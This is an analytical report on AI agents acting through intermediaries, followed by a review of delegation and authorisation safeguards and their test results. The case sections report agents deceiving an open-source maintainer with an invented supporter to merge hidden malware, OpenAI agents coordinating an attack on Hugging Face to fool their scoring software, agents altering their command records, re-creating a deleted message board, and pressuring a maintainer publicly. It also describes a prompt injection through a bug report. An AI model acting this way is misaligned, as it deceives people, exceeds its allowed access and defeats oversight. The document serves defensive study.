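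No one had told the agents to use the open internet only to download tools, or to leave real people alone. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training (training meant to make them act as their developers intend) would not need such instructions. The agent therefore broke no explicit rule from AISI when it contacted the maintainer, which makes the case weaker evidence that agents disobey clear instructions. The case also shows what may happen when a company restricts the commands an agent can run but doesn't say which people it may try to influence.

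AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent might have believed, at least some of the time, that they were part of the exercise. Its efforts to make the second account look independent don't settle this, because a simulated maintainer would also have needed convincing. The uncertainty matters for judging the agent's intentions, but whatever the agent believed, a merged pull request would have infected the computers of anyone who installed the program.

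Outside experts disagreed about how surprising the incidents were. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents without filters and with open internet access attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that if you ask an AI system to hack, "it hacks", and warned that talk of AI going rogue can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, was more worried because agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes, although the developers had strong financial reasons to prevent this.

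Mitchell's point explains why the agent attacked. Human hackers also deceive people to get access, so a model asked to hack may treat deception as a standard technique. The wholesale company's assistant has a very different task, and AISI's case gives little reason to think the assistant would invent a finance director's approval to resolve a customer's request. The case is better evidence of ability, because the agent kept trying for more than a day to persuade a person who stood in its way, answered that person's objections, and invented a second person to support its story.

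The account of the agent's plans depends on its recorded reasoning, which is weaker evidence than its public messages. A smaller model summarised that reasoning for AISI. The Record reports that the smaller model appeared to refuse partway through, stating that it would not help with plans for social engineering, and then resumed the summary. AISI took this as support for its view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. Anthropic's own research has found that models' recorded reasoning is often inaccurate, although work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests it may still be very informative. Reuters found the false statements in the archived messages, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the summary.

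AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. According to The Record, it then reviewed all 122 runs, with more than 212,000 messages, and began to scan about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour. That scan could help estimate how often such behaviour occurs across a large number of samples, which most incident reports lack the data to do. It would cover only AISI's own tests and only behaviour it can recognise.

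AISI also plans an independent review by METR, but the two organisations had not agreed on its scope when AISI published its account. A useful review would rerun the exercise with correct prompts, and then with an explicit rule against contacting outsiders. Comparing those runs would show how much of the behaviour came from the faulty prompts and how much a simple instruction would have prevented.

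### How agents recruited one another at OpenAI

AISI's agents found a few messages from earlier runs, but earlier that month agents at OpenAI had built a much larger system for getting one another to act. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

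OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into its own target program. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. Most of the agents that went looking had been given an impossible task by mistake. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the software that scored their work operated, so that they could fool it.

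The recruiting began with a request for help. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. One agent then became the coordinator because it saw too many others duplicating work. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, who often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 15 to 49 per cent.

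The coordinator's share of all assignments fell from nearly 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent two days later, partly because other coordinators became more active. Removing the first coordinator might therefore have slowed the recruiting without ending it.

Some agents had the job of recruiting others for risky experiments. In one kind of experiment, an agent had to try to take down its own target program so that the group could learn whether the system would replace that program with an easier one. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One recruiter told an agent that it had nothing left to lose in the scoring and that its help would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit".

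These experiments were indirect changes in the strict sense, because a recruiter couldn't run them on another agent's target but could persuade that agent to do so. An inventory of tool types alone would not show this, since the agents had similar tools but each had its own target. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents were willing to sacrifice their own tasks.

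Agents needed less pressure to join the attack itself. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return data they should have withheld. After another agent repeated this and posted the result, hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

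The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most still joined, because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Reviewers in the approval experiments could also disregard a threat they had recognised.

It is hard to say how much the coordinators caused. An agent that read about a working method might have used it without being told to. To measure the effect of an assignment, investigators would have to rerun the agents with the same information on the board but without the assignments. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because they had no access to the main model involved, which was unreleased. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access it either.

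The figures of 1,200 and 700 also don't show what share of agents were willing to take part. Only a minority of the agents that OpenAI launched used the board, and some of those stopped running before the attack began. The figure of more than 90 per cent is closer to such a rate, but it describes agents that had already chosen to spend hours on a forbidden message board, mostly to look for ways to cheat. Those agents may have been much easier to recruit than the rest.

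Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had about 1,300 very long transcripts. To analyse them, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they mentioned every redaction important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

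Another limitation is that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent made the record show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found only small tests of this kind, but they can't rule out having missed larger cases. Anyone tracing a change back through a chain of agents has to consider that one of them may have altered the record.

Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. No agent's refusal stopped the attack. According to Scientific American, OpenAI researchers said the company tried to close the channel by rebuilding the software store, revoking login details and deleting the board, but the agents then re-created it by another method.

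### Four shorter cases

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. By Shambaugh's account, the post did not get the code accepted. The agent's anonymous operator later said they hadn't told it to write the post, a claim outsiders can't easily verify.

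The post shows that an agent publicly pressured a person who controlled a code change. It is less clear whether the agent still hoped to get its code merged, since it could also have been retaliating against a decision it regarded as final. Either way, a maintainer who expects a public attack after each refusal might start to accept more requests, and no record of the accepted code would show why.

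An AI agent was the intermediary in the Cline incident, also in February 2026. Cline is a coding agent, and its developers used another AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could take control of the sorting agent by putting instructions in a bug report and, through further steps, obtain the login details for publishing new versions of Cline. Someone then published an altered version that installed a second AI agent, which users had not requested, on their computers. The altered version was available for about eight hours before Cline's developers replaced it.

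A person started this chain, so the case is not evidence that an AI agent would choose such a route. It does show that the attack AppOmni demonstrated on ServiceNow's tickets also works on a live project. The sorting agent's access helped an outsider go from filing a bug report to publishing software, which outsiders could not do directly.

Meta's support chatbot reportedly changed account details for people who asked it to. They didn't need to invent a persona or hide an instruction in other text. Like the wholesale company's ticket script, the chatbot was a confused deputy. The requesters here were also people, but a chatbot that doesn't check who is asking would presumably do the same for an AI agent.

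The best-known older case comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

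The testers helped GPT-4 a great deal, though people often retell the test as a model hiring and deceiving someone on its own. They suggested using TaskRabbit, and a person operated the website because GPT-4 couldn't browse it. GPT-4 did come up with the excuse itself, so the test is reasonable evidence that it could produce a plausible lie when a person challenged it, but weak evidence that it would have thought of this approach unaided. Mythos 5 had no such help in AISI's exercise. It chose the maintainer as its target and created the second account without anyone suggesting either.

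### The cases side by side

| Case | Intermediary | Restriction on the requester | Route | Outcome | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, pull request | Project maintainer | Only maintainers could merge code | Hidden malware, invented supporter, emails | Code not merged | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal |
| AISI, shared accounts | Agents in later runs | AISI kept the runs separate | Public messages with instructions and accounts | Later agents used them | AISI ended the runs |
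| Hugging Face | Other OpenAI agents | Each agent had its own target and was supposed to be isolated | Assignments, recruiters, shared results | About 700 agents joined the attack | Runs ended and Hugging Face cut off access |
| matplotlib | Project maintainer | Only maintainers could merge code | Public attack on the maintainer | Code not merged | The maintainer kept to his refusal |
| Cline | Agent sorting bug reports | Outsiders could not publish new versions | Instructions in a bug report | Altered version available for about eight hours | Developers replaced it |
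| Meta | Support chatbot | Requesters could not make the change themselves | A plain request | Account details changed | Nothing, in the reported cases |
| GPT-4 | Hired worker | A CAPTCHA kept programs out | A paid task and a lie | The worker solved the puzzle | Nothing |

A person started the chain in the Cline and Meta cases, and an AI agent did in the others.

Both maintainers refused, while the AI intermediaries mostly did what someone asked of them. But maintainers of open-source projects regularly receive code from strangers and expect to reject some of it, and the TaskRabbit worker, who was paid for a small and apparently harmless job, did as the model asked. These incidents therefore don't show that people are reliable and agents are not. The wholesale company's administrator is somewhere between the maintainers and the worker. She has the authority to refuse, but the request comes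 from her own company's assistant, and most of its earlier requests were probably sound.

The outcomes also carry different weight because different things went wrong. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped the summer's incidents together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. According to The Record, AISI said its agent's main strategy was to deceive people, which had not happened in the OpenAI incident or in similar ones at Anthropic. Despite its size, the Hugging Face case is therefore weak evidence about whether agents will lie to a company's staff, but it is the most relevant case in the table for a company that lets many agents exchange messages.

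When someone other than the requester intervened in time, they could see the request or its effects. Demir could read the pull request because GitHub had made it public, and Hugging Face could see activity on its own servers. An email from the assistant to the administrator isn't visible to others in this way. If she raises the limit because of a false claim, the first person to notice may be an accountant who finds months later that customer 4471 can't pay.

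Investigators can't work out how often such incidents occur from only the reports that companies choose to publish. According to The Decoder, METR considers it necessary to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases. This could produce rates for agents inside AI companies, but an ordinary business would have to start from its own changes. The wholesale company could draw a random sample of 500 credit-limit raises from the past year, including raises that nobody has questioned, and check whether a message from the assistant prompted each one.

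## Tests of safeguards that follow a request through a chain

The wholesale company could review past credit-limit raises to learn how often its assistant had prompted one, but only after the limits had changed. Several recent systems are designed to block such a change when an agent attempts it. They check the permissions of everyone whose request led to the action, as well as those of the agent carrying it out.

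*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) identifies problems with two simpler rules. Under the first, every agent inherits the full authority of the person who started the work, so an agent that only has to format a letter might also be able to delete a database. Under the second, every agent acts only under its own identity and may lack the permissions to finish the job. The second rule also doesn't solve the wholesale company's problem, because the deployment agent can still do anything its own account permits, whoever asked. The paper treats the first requester's authorisation as necessary but not sufficient for later access. It adds that no widely deployed system fully solves this for agents that delegate to one another.

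### Intersecting permissions

A permission can be written as a pair of an action and a resource. Let P_A be the assistant's permissions and P_D the deployment agent's:

P_A = {(read, customer database), (create, tickets), (send, messages)}

P_D = {(read, customer database), (write, customer database), (write, code repository)}

P_A ∩ P_D = {(read, customer database)}

Suppose every tool call passes through a gateway, software that records who asked whom and checks each call before it runs. On the deployment agent's route, the gateway handles four calls.

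| Call | Whose permissions must cover it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads customer 4471's record | The assistant's | Allowed |
| The assistant sends the new value to the deployment agent | The assistant's | Allowed |
| The deployment agent reads customer 4471's record | Both agents' | Allowed |
| The deployment agent sets the limit to 50,000 | Both agents' | Refused, because the assistant may not write to the customer database |

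On the same night, the finance manager might tell the deployment agent to correct thirty mistyped limits. The gateway allows the write because both she and the agent have permission to write to the database. The deployment agent uses the same account for her request and the assistant's. The refusal of the assistant's request doesn't depend on how it was worded or whether the deployment agent believed it.

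Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, built and tested a gateway of this kind. Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), made up of permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data, and prohibited combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines their scopes:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The permitted sets can only shrink, and the list of prohibitions can only grow.

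Keeping resources and actions in separate lists can allow an action that the assistant has no permission to take. Suppose the company classes filing a ticket as a "write". The assistant's lists then contain "write", because it may file tickets, and "customer database", because it may read that database. The deployment agent's lists also contain both, so the combined scope permits a write to the customer database, even though the assistant has no permission to write to it. Muruaga warns that coarse action types weaken the check, and offers an optional map that specifies the resources for each action type. To prevent this problem, the company would need that map or a separate action type for tickets.

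The prohibited combinations address tasks that an agent splits into parts that look harmless on their own. For example, the company could forbid agents from both updating a customer's risk class and running the credit-limit recalculation in the same session.

Muruaga proves two results. First, no agent can reach more resources than the one that delegated to it, if each agent inherits a record of how much of the shared budget the chain has already used. Second, no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that every such outcome needs at least one pair of actions on the list and the gateway processes actions one at a time. The list applies only within a single session, so an assistant could get past it by requesting the new risk class on Monday and the recalculation in a new session on Tuesday.

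### Tokens that only narrow

A delegation token is a signed digital record of what its holder may do. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe a broker that issues and checks such tokens:

1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker.
2. The first token comes from a person who has logged in.
3. When an agent delegates a subtask, the broker issues a new token that covers only that subtask, works only for the receiving agent and soon expires.
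4. The broker checks the token at every tool call and logs the chain of delegation.
5. If someone withdraws a token, every token derived from it stops working.

Delegation can carry other conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes a limit on how many times agents may pass a task on and a form of delegation that is valid only if several people or agents approve it.

The assistant's token doesn't cover writing to the customer database, so no token derived from it does either. But the deployment agent has its own database login, which it needs for releases. If the database accepts that login, the agent can run the assistant's correction without presenting a token. To prevent the indirect change, the database must refuse the agent's own login for work that began with someone else's request.

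### Carrying a record of the request

The database can do this only if each call arrives with its history. Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, defines authorisation over that history instead of over credentials. Let s₀ be the first step of a task and C₀ the permissions it carries. Each later step must continue the one before it and carry no additional permissions, so

Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀.

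If C₀ lacks permission to write to the customer database, every later step lacks it too, so the same agent with the same credentials may write in one history but not in another. For example, the deployment agent wrote for the finance manager but not for the assistant.

The proof covers only steps within the recorded history. Gallo states that ruling out changes outside it also requires checking every call and attributing each change to the request that caused it. Attribution is much harder. If the deployment agent reads the assistant's message and then starts what looks like a new task, the record begins with the deployment agent and the write passes.

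One way to close this gap is to track information as well as delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where content came from. It argues that an authorization decision needs both. The first graph is used to determine what authority is available, and the second to determine whether the content behind an action should be allowed to prompt it. The assistant's message would appear in the second graph even if the deployment agent treated the work as its own.

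But a customer's complaint would appear there too. Customers can't write to the database, so a rule that allowed only what every source is permitted to do would block any correction that began with a complaint. The company has to decide which sources limit an action and which only supply facts. Zhou and Zhang similarly observe that information can influence an agent's decision without granting it authority.

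### Grants tied to a purpose

DelegateGuard, a system by Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, ties permissions to the reason for a task. Each grant has seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

A grant consists of the holder h, the purpose p, the labels L of the data the holder may handle, the operations O, the destinations S, the number of further delegations d, and a mark r showing whether someone has revoked the grant. A reference monitor outside the language model allows an action only if the action fits every part of the grant and nobody has revoked that grant or any grant above it.

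In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to another agent. A clause hidden in the contract instructs the reader to send the confidential terms to an outside web address. The formatting agent's grant lists the user as the only destination, so the monitor blocks the transfer. If the user cancels the task, the formatting agent loses its grant even if it starts work later.

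Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that such a monitor can't stop an agent from leaking a secret through a permitted destination that outsiders can see. The monitor doesn't read the content of messages, so it gives the same verdict on a harmless message and an otherwise identical one that contains a secret. The argument has the same form as the earlier one about severity ratings. A grant to "correct credit limits" would likewise cover both a justified raise to 50,000 and an unjustified one.

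### When an earlier agent becomes suspect

Permissions that were sound when an agent delegated a task may be unsafe by the time another agent carries it out. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, therefore separate the authority an agent has received, D, from the part it may use at time t, E(t), with

E(t) ⊆ D.

For each request, the system verifies the agent's identity and the chain of delegation, and checks that the action is within D. It then determines which earlier agents matter for this action and looks up the latest security report on each. A report on one agent can restrict writes but still allow reads. If a required report is missing or out of date, the system refuses the action.

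Suppose the finance manager orders corrections through the assistant, and the company lets the assistant pass on write permission for that task. At 2 p.m. the assistant sends the corrections to the deployment agent. At 4 p.m. a monitoring tool reports that the assistant has been following instructions hidden in a customer's email. When the release starts at 10 p.m., the system refuses the corrections but still lets the deployment agent read the records. Releases that don't involve the assistant continue.

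Reports also travel up the chain. If the deployment agent reads a malicious file, the system reassesses the assistant's work on the same task without restricting its other tasks. The system can also put the affected branch into a "jail" mode with very few permissions.

The design depends on a detector that Khan and Syed don't provide. If the report on the assistant arrived the next morning, the limits would already have changed. In AISI's hacking exercise, three days passed before anyone noticed. An assistant that works normally but misreads a customer's email would not trigger a report. Khan and Syed derive five properties from their definitions and work through their example decisions by hand, but the paper contains no measurements.

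### What the tests measured

The other systems have test results. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, except in the last row, which shows how many actions a compromised agent could reach.

| Test | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga: 544 attempts to steal data | 100% | 0% |
| Muruaga: 510 attempts to cause direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Muruaga: attempts to destroy data or remove users, attack call inserted | 38.6% | 4.0% |
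| Muruaga: attempts to manipulate records, attack call inserted | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Tran-Truong and colleagues: 45 attacked conversations | 84.4% | 20.0% |
| Tran-Truong and colleagues: 26 attacks designed around the safeguard | 18 of 26 | 3 of 26 |
| Safin and colleagues: unsafe tasks after an attack on a reviewing agent | 100% | 0% |
| Dantuluri and Sundi: reachable actions out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |

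For credit limits, the rows on direct harm and manipulation matter more than the one on theft. Stealing data takes at least two actions, reading and sending, which the gateway can prohibit as a pair, but changing a record often takes only one action, which the agent is already allowed to perform. In the tests with an inserted attack call, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event, and the other four succeeded because a pair was missing from the list of prohibitions. The theft result also depends on that list, since removing a single pair raised the success rate from 0 to 39.9 per cent.

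These benchmarks mainly test an agent's use of tools. Muruaga tested delegation itself with 99 constructed chains of two to eight steps, and the gateway returned the expected verdict on all of them. This is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but weaker evidence that the rules suit a real company.

Many of the perfect scores follow from how the researchers defined the attacks. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any correct monitor would have blocked the 45 attacks in their first test, because each one involved an action outside the grant. When they gave the same situations to two small open models, one proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and the other in 44, which at least shows that models can propose the actions the monitor is meant to block.

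In the attacked conversations, all nine remaining leaks went through a code-review comment that outsiders could read, as the proof would predict. An ordinary list of permitted destinations also let through 3 of the 26 designed attacks. In ten further cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list blocked none.

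The safeguard also depends on the first grant being correct. Adding one outside address to that grant for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks through. Some other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to send, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) counted actions that reached a database, which makes its test the closest to the deployment agent's route. A reviewing agent approved tasks, and another agent carried them out on records of 1,000 real emails. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each. In one attack, they replaced the reviewing agent with a routine that forged approvals. Every unsafe task went through when there was no safeguard, but none did with signed tokens and a separate policy check, even though the reviewing agent remained compromised.

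They then tested each safeguard separately against an attacker who also had the key for signing tokens. Tokens alone stopped no unsafe tasks, while the policy check alone stopped all of them. A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued an approval, but not that the action is permissible. They ran the 60 tasks only once per condition. They also derived the first policy from the labels they used to grade the results. A policy written without those labels worked equally well, but the same group wrote both.

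Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, as the design assumes. They tested the broker on artificial actions without a live model, haven't released the code, and work for a company that sells a related product.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. DelegateGuard takes 1 to 2 microseconds per decision and the broker about 2.6. Muruaga's gateway takes at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, excluding network delays. Unfinished tasks are a bigger problem. In 949 test cases, the share of users' tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the researcher simulated a person who could approve those actions. A real approver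 would also take time and make mistakes.

### What current frameworks lack

A company that builds its agents with a popular toolkit gets little of this by default. Dantuluri and Sundi set eight requirements:

- every action traces back to a person's grant;
- permissions only narrow as agents delegate;
- a stolen credential doesn't work for anyone else;
- credentials expire quickly;
- keys change automatically;
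- a withdrawn permission stops working promptly;
- a log that nobody can secretly alter records every privileged action; and
- software outside the model makes the decisions.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building systems of agents, met none of the requirements in their default settings. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, fully met only the requirement for short-lived credentials. It partly met five others and lacked narrowing and a complete log.

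The researchers based LangGraph's ratings on running a scripted agent in it, CrewAI's and AutoGen's on inspecting their code, and MCP's on reading its specification. A second table rates MCP differently on changing keys, withdrawing permissions and logging, though both tables rate it as lacking narrowing. The makers of the three toolkits don't claim that they are authorisation systems, and a developer can add the missing checks. If the wholesale company used LangGraph without those checks, the deployment agent's write to the credit limit would go through.

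Even when a specification is sound, deployed systems may not meet it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40 per cent offered tools without checking who was calling. Surapani and colleagues find few documented deployments that reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let them contest it later.

### When a person carries out the change

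The administrator reads the assistant's message and enters the new limit in the database an hour later. The gateway receives a call under her login, with her at the start of the chain, and allows the change because she has permission to write. All of these safeguards would need a link between the message and her decision, but that link exists only in her memory.

The company could require her to enter the ticket or message that prompted each change, but she might have forgotten one from a week earlier.

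Recording the link would create another problem if the company then intersected permissions strictly. The assistant can't write to the database, so once it had contacted the administrator about a limit, even to recommend raising it, she could no longer raise that limit.

The administrator may also have already decided, for her own reasons, to raise the limit when the message arrived, but that decision left no record. When an agent makes the change, the record of requests can sometimes show whether it had separate authorisation. If the finance manager and the assistant both ask the deployment agent for the same correction, the manager's request is enough to authorise it. Khan and Syed judge each request by the particular chain that supports it, and don't let the agent choose a chain just to escape a restriction. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar rule in a system called VERA, where an agent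 keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

Like the rule that every ticket must carry a capability, intersection blocks well-founded requests from the assistant. Even the finance manager's request fails if it goes through the assistant, unless the company has given the assistant permission to pass it on.

The usual remedy is an approval that covers one exact operation. For actions with a large potential impact, Muruaga's gateway requires a single-use approval tied to the action, its details and the session. In SUDP, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, a separate component holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that the user approved. If the administrator approves "set customer 4471's limit to 50,000, once", the deployment agent can't use that approval for 60,000 or for customer 4472. But the approval would be just as valid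 if she gave it because the assistant lied to her.

### Proposals for the human step

One proposal is to label messages from an agent. The company's mail system could add the line "Sent by an AI agent that may not change credit limits" to each of the assistant's messages. The mail system has to add it because an agent that invents a colleague, as one did in AISI's exercise, probably wouldn't label its own messages. Messages the assistant sent through outside accounts would not have the label. The SAGA system, also in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies a related idea to agents by separating permission to contact another agent from authorisation of what the sender then asks for.

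The tests in this section don't measure how people respond to such a label. Experiments with AI intermediaries suggest that the label could help or harm. In *EAIR*, no restricted data got through once the software attached the requester's identity and permissions, but reviewers checked claims less often when the sender had power over them. The administrator has seen many sound requests from the assistant, so seeing its name on a message might reassure her. Researchers could vary the label in a trial with real administrators.

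Another proposal is to check a request's claims without relying on the sender, for instance by having software look up a claimed approval and show the administrator the result. Safin and colleagues tested a related measure in a second attack, where a retrieved document falsely claimed that someone had already approved the task. The reviewing agent let no unsafe task through, but the false claim also led it to reject 49.1 per cent of the legitimate tasks.

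The researchers then used another model call to remove claims of approval before the reviewing agent read the text. The agent now rejected only 7.4 per cent of the legitimate tasks but approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, which the separate policy check stopped. They attribute the change to what was left for the reviewing agent to reason about. Deleting a false claim of approval also removes a reason to distrust the rest of the message. A note that the company has no record of the approval might therefore help the administrator more than silently deleting the claim.

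The company could also limit what the assistant sends. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a filter that blocked any message containing a marked secret. The filter stopped all 26 designed attacks but also blocked four of five legitimate messages, and only 20 per cent of legitimate tasks succeeded in complete workflows. Filtering out misleading messages would be harder, because a false statement about a customer carries no mark.

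A form might work better than a filter, because if the assistant could send the administrator only a customer number, a proposed limit and a link to the customer's accounts, it couldn't invent an approval or apply pressure. The administrator would also lose any useful explanation that didn't fit the form. A cap of one request per customer per month would reduce the advantage of asking repeatedly, and software could enforce it without judging the content of messages. A customer whose circumstances changed within the month could still telephone.
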